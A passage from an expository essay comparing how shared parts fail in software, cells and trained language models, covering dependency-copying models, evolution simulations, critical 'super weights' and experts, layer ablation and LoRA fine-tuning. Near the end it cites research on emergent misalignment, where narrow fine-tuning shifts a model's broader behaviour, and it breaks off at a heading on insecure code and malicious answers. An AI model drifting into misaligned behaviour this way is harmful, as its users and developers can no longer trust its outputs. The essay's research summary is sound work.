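links. If $mq$ is below 1, the average number of dependencies settles at $mp/(1-mq)$. For example, it settles at two if programmers copy from one file, always link to it and keep half of its dependencies. If $mq$ is above 1, dependencies multiply until nearly every file needs every other. At exactly 1, the average grows with the logarithm of $n$, which is very slow, and Solé and Valverde find that real software seems to grow close to this point. The model then predicts that files with ten times as many users are about a hundred times rarer, much as Myers found in object-oriented programs.

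These hubs form even though programmers in the model don't look for popular files. If 50 files use a library, a programmer who copies any of them may also copy the link to it. A library used by five files is a tenth as likely to gain a user this way. Files therefore gain users in proportion to the number they already have, as in the scale-free networks of Albert and colleagues. Outgoing links don't build up in the same way, because a file gets all its dependencies when it is created. Files copied from the same original also share many dependencies, so clusters form.

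The version for proteins starts with an accident, the duplication of a gene. The model copies a random protein with all its links, deletes each of the copy's links with probability $\delta$, and adds an average of $\alpha$ new ones. Each link has two ends, so the average number of links per protein, $K$, stays constant only if each new protein brings $K/2$ links:

$$\frac{K}{2} = K(1-\delta) + \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad K = \frac{2\alpha}{2\delta - 1}.$$

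With $\delta = 0.75$ and one new link per copy, $K$ is 4. If $\delta$ is below 0.5, the links multiply without limit, and if it is too far above 0.5, the network breaks into separate pieces. Near the boundary, the simulated networks closely match maps of real proteins. They are also modular, though the model includes no selection.

Modularity alone is therefore not evidence that selection favoured modules. *In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* gives this view some support. The protein networks it examines were significantly more modular than randomly rewired versions, but their modules had little biological significance. It also criticises earlier work on gene duplication for measuring how links cluster instead of using $Q$, which scores the best division into modules.

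A by-product can still be useful, as Solé and Valverde accept. A good match also does not prove that programmers work by copying. Myers reproduces some of the same features with a model of refactoring, in which programmers reorganise existing code, so different habits can produce similar graphs. More importantly, tinkering explains what software and cells have in common, but it cannot on its own explain why modules overlap so much more in Linux than in *E. coli*.

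### Tasks that resist division

Some of that overlap may come from the work a system has to do. Valverde (2017), in *Breakdown of Modularity in Complex Networks*, studied the 256 functions that turn three yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output. For each, he looked for the circuit with the fewest logic gates and wires in total. The circuits' modularity scores averaged about 0.2, and the score was roughly zero for five functions.

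Two of Valverde's functions give different outputs for only one of the eight possible input combinations. The first outputs yes if $c$ is yes, or if $b$ is yes and $a$ is no, so $a$ affects only how $b$ is used. The second is a multiplexer, a standard electronic component that outputs $c$ if $a$ is yes and $b$ if $a$ is no. Because $a$ affects both branches of the multiplexer circuit, the branches need a link between them, and modularity falls below the first function's score of about 0.3. Valverde calls this kind of loss a breakdown of modularity. He argues that it can be adaptive, since an engineer or an evolving population that needs a multiplexer has to give up some modularity to get one.

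He connects this to older findings that programs become tangled even when they start with a modular design. As a program grows, distant parts need to exchange information, so programmers add shortcuts between modules. Changes in one module then affect code that seems unrelated.

Valverde's circuits show that a task can force modules to merge. Because the circuits don't age, they don't establish that this is why old programs become tangled. Hurried edits could also tangle a program. Debian's modularity score rose over the last six releases that Villegas and colleagues studied, so modules don't always merge with age.

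The idea applies quite naturally to an operating system's kernel, which has to divide one computer's processors and memory among all the programs running on it. Much of that work requires information from many places at once, so a kernel with completely separate modules might be unable to do the job.

### Protection against the expected

In 1999, Jean Carlson and John Doyle proposed highly optimised tolerance, a theory that applies equally to engineering and natural selection. Protection uses limited resources, and optimisation by either process puts most of them where trouble has been most common. The resulting system tolerates familiar disturbances very well and unexpected ones badly.

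Suppose disturbance $i$ has probability $p_i$ and causes a loss $\ell(r_i)$, which shrinks as more of a resource, $r_i$, goes into protection against it. The best design minimises the expected loss within a total budget $R$:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\,\ell(r_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i r_i \le R.$$

When the budget is divided in the best way, moving a little of it from one disturbance to another brings no gain. If the loss is $c/r_i$ for some constant $c$, then $p_i c/r_i^2$ must be the same for every disturbance, so $r_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. A disturbance that is a hundred times rarer therefore gets a tenth of the protection and does ten times the damage when it occurs.

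For example, suppose a team has 12 days to test for two kinds of fault. One kind makes up 90 per cent of faults and the other 10 per cent, and the damage from a fault is 36 divided by the number of days spent testing for its kind. Under the square-root rule, the team spends nine days testing for the common kind and three for the rare one.

| | Nine days and three | Six days each |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a common fault | 4 | 6 |
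| Cost of a rare fault | 12 | 6 |
| Average cost per fault | 4.8 | 6 |
| Average cost if the two frequencies swap | 11.2 | 6 |

The optimised plan's loss is 20 per cent lower than the equal split's as long as fault frequencies stay the same. If the frequencies swap, its loss is almost twice the equal split's. An unforeseen fault gets no testing, and the formula sets no limit on the loss it causes. An attacker can also make the rare fault happen every time, which causes a loss of 12 under the optimised plan. The equal split has the lowest worst-case loss, so the best plan against random faults differs from the best plan against an attacker.

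Ariane 5 fits this pattern fairly well, because its engineers protected every variable except those that looked safe. But they relied on judgement rather than minimising an expected loss. Most software probably fits the theory even less well, since programmers rarely know how often each fault will occur.

If optimisation has shaped a system, rearranging it at random should make it worse. Debian usually got worse when Fortuna and colleagues shuffled its dependencies, but the copying model could explain that result without any optimisation. New files in that model link only to older ones, which creates layers that shuffling destroys. A more decisive test would compare how often each kind of fault occurs with how much damage it does, because Carlson and Doyle's theory predicts that rarer faults do more damage.

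### When simulated evolution produces modules

Yan and colleagues assume that evolution favours separate modules, but simulations suggest that it does so only under certain conditions.

Kashtan and Alon experimented in 2005 with evolving networks whose goals changed over time. As Valverde describes their results, modules evolved when successive goals combined the same sub-goals in different ways. The best networks were not modular when the goal stayed the same, or when it changed at random to one that had nothing in common with the last.

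A circuit with four inputs illustrates the reason. Suppose it must first compute whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, and later whether at least one of the pairs differs. Both goals require the same two comparisons. If each comparison has its own module, only the step that combines them needs to change, while a tangled circuit may need changes throughout.

Modularity can evolve even when goals stay fixed. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) compared networks selected only for performance with networks selected for both high performance and low connection cost. The second group became significantly more modular and adapted more easily to new environments. Clune and colleagues therefore attribute modularity to the direct advantage of having fewer connections, and treat adaptability as a side effect.

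Whether evolution produces modules also depends on the kind of mutation. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that multiply the strength of a connection by a random number with mutations that add a random number to it. When the goals were modular, only the multiplicative mutations produced modules. Multiplying a strength near zero leaves it near zero, so weak connections tend to stay weak, whereas addition can strengthen them as easily as any others.

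Soyer (2007), in *Emergence and maintenance of functional modules in signaling pathways*, simulated a cell in which two signals reached two parts of the cell through a single shared receptor. Selection constantly rewarded separate responses to the signals, and the pathway readily split in two. The halves stayed separate only as long as mutations that created new interactions were rare. The situation in software is roughly the opposite, because any programmer can add a link in a minute.

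Even a set-up designed to produce modules may not do so reliably. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Selection first rewarded networks that could restore one pattern of active genes after random disruptions, and later rewarded those that could also restore a second pattern. In their most-used example, five of the ten genes had the same state in both patterns and the other five had opposite states. Links between the two groups were a hindrance because one group had to change while the other stayed the same.

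Qin, Gedeon and McKay (2018), in *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?*, repeated the experiment with a standard search algorithm. At first they kept the ten best networks in every generation and chose the parents of the rest through small tournaments. Modularity fell when they introduced the second pattern, but it rose when they stopped keeping the best ten and chose parents in proportion to their performance.

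The way networks exchanged genes also affected modularity. The final modularity score was 0.20 without any exchange, 0.29 with a simple form of exchange, and 0.34 with a form intended to keep modules intact. Even so, modular networks remained fairly rare in the population. Qin and colleagues could often improve a non-modular network by deleting all the links between its two groups by hand, but they could not fully explain why the algorithm had not found these better networks.

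Performance in this experiment measures recovery from random disruption, so it is a kind of robustness. The three sets of networks scored between 0.945 and 0.949, despite their different modularity. All three were close to the scoring formula's maximum of about 0.95, so the similar scores don't prove that modules are useless for recovery. A test with more disruption might have separated them.

### Hubs in living cells

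Evolution also produces heavily shared parts. Marie Csete and John Doyle describe a cell's metabolism as a bow tie. Cells break down many different nutrients into a small set of common molecules, the knot, and build a wide variety of products from them. The knot includes ATP, which supplies energy for much of the cell's work. A cell that gains the ability to digest a new sugar only has to convert it into one of the molecules in the knot, and can then use its existing pathways to build products from it.

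Shared components make cells fragile, as they do software, because a poison that blocks one affects nearly everything in the cell. Cyanide kills by stopping cells from using oxygen to make ATP. Many antibiotics block the ribosome, which makes all of a bacterium's proteins. The regulatory map of *E. coli* does not show that all the bacterium's modules need ATP and ribosomes.

Regulatory networks also have dangerous hubs. Solé and Valverde point to p53, a protein that suppresses tumours. It is a hub in the network of proteins that control human genes, and doctors associate its failure with cancer.

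Software may have one advantage in how its parts are arranged. Myers looked for groups of parts in which each part depends on all the others, directly or indirectly. In five of his six programs, no more than about 4 per cent of the parts belonged to such a group, and in the sixth, a word processor, about 13 per cent did. He notes that this is quite unlike the metabolic networks of various organisms.

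In software, any failure in such a group can disable all of it, so programmers have good reason to avoid these groups. In metabolism, an arrow may mean that a cell can turn one molecule into another. Loops can then provide alternative routes, which would make the cell more robust.

### Programs that survive random edits

Schulte and colleagues found software surprisingly robust to random edits. They tested 22 programs by copying, deleting or swapping pieces of code. They edited only code that the programs' tests ran, because changes elsewhere would have passed automatically. On average, 36.8 per cent of the edited versions still passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent.

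Many of these edits are harmless for ordinary reasons. A program that sorts the left half of a list and then the right half gives the same answer if it does the right half first. Schulte and colleagues examined 35 edited versions of a simple sorting program that had passed its tests, and all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that didn't affect the answer, and six did some unnecessary work.

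Tests for larger programs may not include the inputs on which an edited program gives a wrong answer, and they usually don't check whether it has become slower, uses more memory or has a new security flaw. On average, the tests ran only about 41 per cent of a program's statements. For the audio program oggenc, 22.1 per cent of edits to its low-level code passed one set of tests and 72.3 per cent passed another. When the researchers required the sorting program only to run without crashing, 84.8 per cent of the edits passed.

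Poor tests are unlikely to explain the whole result, since about 27 per cent of edits passed even for simple sorting programs whose tests ran every instruction. But passing the same tests doesn't make two programs equivalent. Schulte and colleagues also planted five bugs in each of 11 programs and withheld the tests that would reveal them. In eight of the programs, at least one edited version passed the ordinary tests and a withheld test that the unedited program had failed. If random edits can remove bugs without changing the ordinary test results, they can presumably add bugs that way too.

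These figures are hard to compare with figures for living things because a test suite gives only a pass or fail, while natural selection can act on a tiny disadvantage over many generations, particularly in a large population. Some of the edits that passed would probably count as harmful by that stricter standard. Schulte and colleagues cite estimates that roughly 16 per cent of certain mutations in fruit flies, and 30 per cent in humans and their relatives, have effectively no consequence for survival or reproduction, so software looks at least as tolerant as either on the raw numbers.

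In a more direct test of whether origin matters, the same researchers took a working sorting program written by people, made random edits, kept the versions that still passed, and repeated this up to 250 times. The programs became more tolerant of further edits. Part of the gain came from useless extra instructions, but a small gain remained when the researchers did not allow the programs to grow. A process resembling evolution therefore made a designed program more robust to random edits, the kind of disturbance used in that process. This result gives no reason to expect the same program to tolerate a missing library any better.

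These edits also do not show what happens when a hub fails. The researchers chose places to edit at random and counted how many whole programs passed, but did not compare edits in heavily used functions with edits elsewhere. A program could tolerate a third of all edits and still fail completely whenever one particular function stops working.

### Costs, disturbances and repair

Whether a system was designed or evolved matters indirectly, because it affects how hard it is to add parts and links. A programmer may spend days writing a new function but can link to an existing one by typing its name. Genomes gain spare parts by accident when genes duplicate, but a new regulatory link requires a protein that binds to the right stretch of DNA.

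In the earlier example of two groups of three parts, sharing one helper reduces the number of parts from eight to seven but leaves the number of links unchanged. A penalty on parts therefore favours sharing, while a penalty on links favours neither design. This may be one reason why the networks of Clune and colleagues, which were penalised for connections, became modular, while many of Valverde's circuits, which he chose for having few gates as well as few wires, did not. An engineer who could copy parts freely but was penalised for every link would probably build something more like the bacterium.

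How widely a disturbance spreads often matters more than whether the system was designed or evolved. A mutation begins in one cell, and if that cell dies, its neighbours carry on. A bug in a new version of the Linux kernel reaches every computer that installs it. Even if a random change were equally likely to be fatal to one cell and one computer, the computers would fail together and the cells would not. Bacteria can also fail together, despite having evolved, when an antibiotic reaches a whole population whose ribosomes all have the same weakness.

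Fast repair can more than make up for frequent failure. A part that fails every 1,000 days and takes ten days to repair is out of order about 1 per cent of the time. One that fails every 100 days and takes an hour to repair is out of order about 0.04 per cent of the time. Programmers can repair a shared function once and send the correction to everyone who uses it. A bacterium that loses an essential gene usually dies, and the population recovers because other cells divide. Neither kind of repair helps much when the damage is permanent, as when the attackers who compromised LiteLLM copied their victims' keys.

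None of these studies varies whether a system was designed or evolved while holding constant the penalties, disturbances and chances of repair it faces. The simulations come closest. In them, evolution alone produced both modular and tangled networks, depending on the goals, the penalty for links and the details of the search. This is good evidence against a general rule that evolution separates parts and design entangles them. We still don't know how much of the difference between Linux and *E. coli* would remain if programmers and bacteria faced the same penalties. Neural networks are trained, which is neither design in the usual sense nor natural selection, so their origin is an equally poor guide to how their parts will fail.

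## Shared parts inside a trained neural network

Engineers choose the layout of a neural network, and training sets its weights, which determine how strongly each part affects the next. A large language model has billions of weights. During training, a program compares the model's predictions with real text, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Unlike mutations, which are random, these changes are calculated, but nobody decides which weights will serve which task.

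Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of several thousand numbers for each token. Each layer takes these lists as input and adds its results to the numbers in them. Because layers add to the numbers instead of replacing them, an early layer's contribution can pass straight to the last layer. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately with thousands of small units called neurons. All the heads and feed-forward blocks use the same lists for input and output, so the model has a shared component before training begins.

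### More features than dimensions

Each feature in a language model represents a property of the text, such as being in French. A network would be easiest to understand if each feature had its own neuron. Trained networks seldom have this structure because of superposition, which *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) describes as multiple features sharing a limited set of dimensions.

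Suppose a network has only two neurons but needs to represent three features. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad v_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. If only feature 1 is present, the results for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and treating negative results as zero correctly leaves only feature 1. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the result for each is only 0.5. If all three are present, they cancel out and the network detects nothing.

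Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together. Training favours it because representing an extra feature improves predictions whenever that feature appears, while interference matters only when features coincide. A space with thousands of dimensions instead of two has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, so each pair of features interferes much less.

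It also turns neurons into shared components. If the second neuron in the example fails, feature 1 is unaffected, but features 2 and 3 both produce −0.5 on the remaining neuron, so the network can no longer distinguish them.

### Whether trained networks have modules

Two tasks can use the same neuron but different weights, so Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among the weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask that could switch weights off but not otherwise change them. The masked network had to perform one part of the original task with as few weights as possible. The weights left on were that part's module.

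In one experiment, a network had to either add or multiply two numbers. The two operations shared fewer weights in the middle layers than at the input and output, so the network had partly separated them. In another experiment, networks received four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$. The networks learned addition twice, with few weights in common, whereas a programmer would write one addition function and call it twice. When the researchers removed the weights for one sum from a simple feed-forward network, accuracy on that sum fell from 100 to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the other was still 94 per cent. When they did the same in a recurrent network, which processes its input in repeated steps, accuracy was 2 per cent on the sum whose weights were removed and 100 per cent on the other.

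Learning the same thing twice keeps damage local but uses data inefficiently, because each adder learns only from its own examples. A shared adder would get more training, much as a shared helper function can get more testing.

These small networks had more weights than they needed. Csordás and colleagues also trained a network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, and it shared few weights between tasks until it had no unused ones left. A language model has to fit a very wide range of tasks into its weights, so we might expect more sharing.

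Large language models are partly modular. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they used pairs of similar problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two problems by how sensitive the answer was to that activity.

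They then compared the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each pair of tasks. The average overlap was 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.1 per cent at most, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than chance would produce. This is partly because the important neurons are concentrated in the same layers.

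To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers replaced the activity of one task's top neurons and measured the effect on other tasks.

| Domain of the altered neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |
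| Average over all task pairs | 25.9% | 2.5% |

Most of the damage stayed within the domain, just as damage in the arthropod habitats stayed mostly within modules. In GPT-2, an older model that could not do the reasoning tasks, the neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. This suggests that the modules reflect how the newer models solve the problems and not just the vocabulary of each domain.

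In the simulations by Clune and colleagues, networks became modular because the simulations penalised connections. Language-model training doesn't normally penalise a model for using many neurons at once, so Han and colleagues suggest that modules form because learning one kind of reasoning would disturb another that used the same neurons. This is plausible, but they studied finished models and did not vary the training to test it.

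Their scoring method also gives a score of zero to any neuron whose activity is the same for both problems in a pair, however much the model depends on it. A part that does the same job for every input would therefore not appear among any task's top neurons, although losing it could make the model fail at every task.

Modules can also exist without separate neurons. Suppose one function uses the sum of two neurons' activity and another uses the difference. Losing either neuron damages both functions, but setting the sum to zero while leaving the difference alone disables only the first. Saha and colleagues looked for such combinations, called subspaces, in small recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks. They tried to separate the task of responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus from the task of judging which of two stimuli was stronger. They scored each attempt by how selectively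 the removal of one part harmed one task and spared the other.

In networks that used the function tanh to calculate each neuron's output, dividing the neurons between the tasks scored 0.00, while dividing the activity into subspaces scored up to 0.47. In networks that used softplus instead, dividing the neurons scored 0.59. The choice of function therefore affected whether the modules lined up with neurons.

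Saha and colleagues also found separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. They checked whether similar inputs ended up close together in a subspace but didn't remove the subspace, so their finding is weaker evidence about the effects of damage. It doesn't conflict with the results of Han and colleagues, who put grammar and word meaning in the same domain. Subspaces are useful to an engineer who wants to change one function deliberately, but they offer little protection when a neuron fails.

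### Circuits that serve more than one task

A circuit is a set of parts in a model that carry out a task together. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two circuits in GPT-2 Medium, a fairly small language model, in their paper *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. In the name task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave somebody a ring, and it has to predict "Matthew". In the colour task, it reads a list of three coloured objects and has to give the colour of one of them.

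The researchers replaced each attention head's output with its output on a different input and measured how much the answer changed. They then worked backwards to the heads that influenced the most important ones. Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word and end with "mover" heads that copy a word from the text into the answer. In between, the name circuit steers the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the colour circuit steers them towards the right object. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2 per cent for at least one task, 25 (78 per cent) did so for both.

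GPT-2 Medium gets only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions right. When the researchers adjusted four heads to make the colour circuit work more like the name circuit, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the two tasks share a mechanism. A fault in the mover heads would therefore probably harm performance on both tasks, although a user would see no connection between them.

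Csordás and colleagues found that sharing depended more on whether two functions used the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions were. In their networks that learned addition twice, the two sums had separate inputs and outputs, whereas all the heads in a transformer work on the same running list, which probably makes reuse much easier.

The 78 per cent figure is specific to these two tasks, both of which end by copying a word from a list. Merullo and colleagues also say that they have no exact way to measure overlap, and that a circuit for comparing numbers in GPT-2 Small has essentially nothing in common with the name circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming that parts are or are not reused in a new setting. It reports partial reuse between symbolic and ordinary-language versions of a task, but both versions required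 a yes or no answer, so the shared part may have produced the answer without doing any of the reasoning.

Larger models may also have a much more general shared component. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compare part of a model's activity to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. In a brain with such a workspace, a small set of representations is available for speech, deliberate reasoning and other flexible uses, while most processing is automatic, such as adjusting one's posture (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026).

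According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the researchers identify the workspace by measuring how each pattern of activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts the model is ready to put into words. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache's commentary on the research, notes that the workspace lies in a band of intermediate layers.

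A workspace of this kind would be a hub between modules. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and social reasoning use mostly separate neurons, but the two could still need the same workspace to combine their results. Damage to the workspace should then impair many kinds of deliberate reasoning at once, while leaving more automatic abilities, such as fluent grammar, largely intact.

### Single weights and experts

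The hubs with the largest known effects are much smaller. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed one of the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B. Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.11 to 35.14 per cent, not far above the 29 per cent or so expected from guessing. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from under 6 to more than 1,200. When the researchers kept this weight and removed the 7,000 largest others, average accuracy was still 69.22 per cent.

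The critical weight is in the feed-forward block of an early layer, where it multiplies an already large number. This produces a huge value that passes along the running list to all later layers, with the same size and position whatever the prompt. Han and colleagues' scoring method would probably miss this hub, because its activity hardly differs between two similar problems.

The critical weight makes the model less likely to predict common words such as "the". Given a prompt that says summer is hot and ends with "winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4 per cent. Without the weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0 per cent. When the researchers restored the huge value but not the weight, the model regained only about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

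The same kind of hub appears in mixture-of-experts models, which replace feed-forward blocks with sets of smaller ones called experts. In each layer, a router picks a few experts for each token. Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* that a handful of experts produce huge values like the one in Llama-7B. They compared removing these experts with removing others at random.

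| Model | Critical experts | Average score before | Without the critical experts | Without random experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.36 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.53 |

The DeepSeek-R1 scores come from harder tests of mathematics, science and programming, so they are not directly comparable with the others. But the pattern is the same in all four models, and it resembles the one Albert and colleagues found in scale-free networks, which tolerated random losses much better than the loss of hubs.

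Su and colleagues trace the damage to attention. The huge values cause attention heads to give much of their attention to a few tokens, called attention sinks, which the heads need to distribute the rest properly. Without the critical experts, the sinks collapse, which disrupts attention throughout the model.

The same experts were critical for different kinds of text, and they stayed the same after developers trained a base model to be a chat model. Yu and colleagues also found critical weights in the same positions before and after this kind of training. Products built on the same pretrained model may therefore share a weak point.

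It is unclear whether every language model has critical weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on ten models. In five, they removed weights at positions that Yu and colleagues' method had already identified, and perplexity rose by orders of magnitude every time. Removing a single weight from Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test from 80.3 to 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing.

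Subramanian and colleagues removed two of the largest weights in the other five models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon does not apply to all language models. However, Yu and colleagues find critical weights by looking for the huge values these weights produce, and point out that a critical weight need not be the largest. The five unaffected models may therefore have critical weights that Subramanian and colleagues did not remove.

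Weights rarely disappear by accident, but engineers often compress models by rounding the weights or removing some of them. A method that treats all weights alike can damage the critical ones. Yu and colleagues found that simple rounding works much better if it preserves the critical weights and the huge values they produce. Each model they examined had at most six critical weights, so protecting them adds little overhead once engineers know where they are.

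Changing these weights can be as harmful as removing them. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 weights they had selected as critical in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science test fell from 60.65 to 26.30 per cent. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of block raised accuracy to 64.18 per cent, though they ran this comparison only once.

### Self-repair and missing layers

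Removing a whole layer often does less damage than removing one critical weight. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy without further training. Models with more layers were more robust. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting the first layer did serious harm, but deleting any other layer barely increased perplexity.

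The running list helps explain this. If each layer adds only a small refinement, removing one leaves the input to later layers nearly unchanged. Image networks with similar connections around their layers also tolerate deletions, while those without them do not. But these connections also carry the huge value produced by a critical weight to every later layer. A layer that contains such a weight is presumably an exception to the general tolerance of deletion.

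McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer changed its output to compensate. They also found that late feed-forward blocks reduce the score of the most likely next token.

A reduction of this kind can produce some repair automatically. Suppose an early layer adds 5 points to the right word's score, and a later block takes away 2 of them because the score is high. Removing the early layer also removes the reason for the reduction, so the final score falls by 3 points instead of 5. This partial repair makes the early layer look less important than it is. Researchers who rely on ablation may therefore underestimate how much a model normally uses a part.

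Tests of next-word prediction can also understate how badly a model is damaged. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports that models scored zero on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and on HumanEval, a programming test, after a layer was deleted or inserted. This does not necessarily contradict the high figures from Lad and colleagues, because a long solution requires many correct predictions in a row, just as Simon's watchmaker Tempus needed a long period without interruption to finish a watch. If a damaged model made a fatal mistake once in every 1,000 words, it would still predict most text well, but it would complete a 5,000-word solution without one less than 1 per cent of the time.

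Removing DeepSeek-R1's ten critical experts also harmed its problem-solving much more than its prediction. Its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18, but its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 97.6 to 4.0 per cent.

The opposite can also happen. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two critical weights from OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, while accuracy on the science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. The model could no longer write sensible text, but it could often still rank the correct answer above three wrong ones. Claims about a model's robustness therefore need to specify both the damage and the test.

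### Architectures meant to separate functions

Engineers adopted mixture-of-experts models mainly for efficiency rather than modularity, since a model that uses only a few experts per token needs less computation. Most experts seem expendable. In the four models that Su and colleagues tested, removing random experts changed the average score by less than 0.2 points. But a few experts still became hubs, even though the feed-forward blocks were divided into thousands of them. All the experts also depend on the same attention layers and running list, and a faulty router could send tokens to the wrong experts.

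*EMO* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained to be more modular. During training, its developers made all the tokens in a document use the same limited pool of experts. Groups of experts came to specialise in particular subjects, although nobody had labelled the documents by subject. The complete model performed as well as standard mixture-of-experts models, and groups of experts remained effective when the developers removed most of the others.

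This is useful evidence of separation, because a group that works without the other experts does not depend on them. But a removed expert adds nothing to the running list, while a faulty one left in place may add wrong values that later layers use. The group also still depends on the attention layers, so a fault in them could disable every subject.

Another approach is to assign functions to experts in advance. Han and colleagues cite work by AlKhamissi and colleagues, who encouraged different experts to specialise in functions similar to those of different brain networks. The resulting models kept their reasoning performance and were easier to interpret and steer.

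The loss in capability therefore seems to be small in these examples. The memory overhead is larger, because a mixture-of-experts model has to store all its experts even though it uses only a few for each token. An operator who needs only one subject could save some of that memory by keeping just that subject's experts.

The evidence for better containment is much weaker. A direct test would compare a modular model with a standard one of equal ability. It would damage the same share of each, first at random and then at the most critical parts, and count how many tasks fail together. The results for *EMO* suggest that modular training could reduce the damage from losing unrelated experts. They do not show that it would keep the whole model from failing when a few critical experts, or the attention layers that all the experts share, are damaged.

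## How changes to shared weights reach other tasks and derived models

Developers change a model's weights every time they train it further. A change meant for one task can affect other tasks that use the same weights, and anyone who later builds on the model inherits the change.

### Why training for one task changes another

Suppose a tiny model has three weights, $u$, $s$ and $v$, all equal to 1. Its output is $u+s$ on task A and $v+s$ on task B, so it outputs 2 on both. A developer then trains it to output 4 on task A, using no examples of task B. The weights $u$ and $s$ affect that output equally and $v$ doesn't affect it, so training raises both $u$ and $s$ to 2. The increase in $s$ also raises the output on task B from 2 to 3.

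Training could have left task B unchanged by raising only $u$. It also raised $s$ because nothing in the examples penalized that change. If the developer had mixed in some examples of task B, errors on those would have kept task B's answer near 2.

In general, let $L_A$ be the error on task A, $f_B$ the model's output on task B, and $\eta$ the size of a training step. One small step on task A changes the output on task B by about

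$$\Delta f_B \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_A\cdot\nabla f_B.$$

Each gradient (the symbol $\nabla$) lists how strongly each weight affects the quantity written after it. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The sum is zero if no weight matters to both tasks, or if the products cancel. Neither is likely, because language models pack many features into the same neurons and reuse circuits between tasks.

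Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found signs of this in language models (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). They fine-tuned models on a narrow task, then compared the change in internal activity on the training prompts with the change on broader test prompts. The two changes overlapped to a moderate or high degree.

Many of the experiments below use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA can adjust it with two thin tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which have only 65,536 entries between them. The 8 is the adapter's rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. The adapter is stored as a separate file, and removing it restores the original model exactly. But while it is attached, it affects the calculation for every input,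 so it can change the model's behavior on tasks it was not trained for.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

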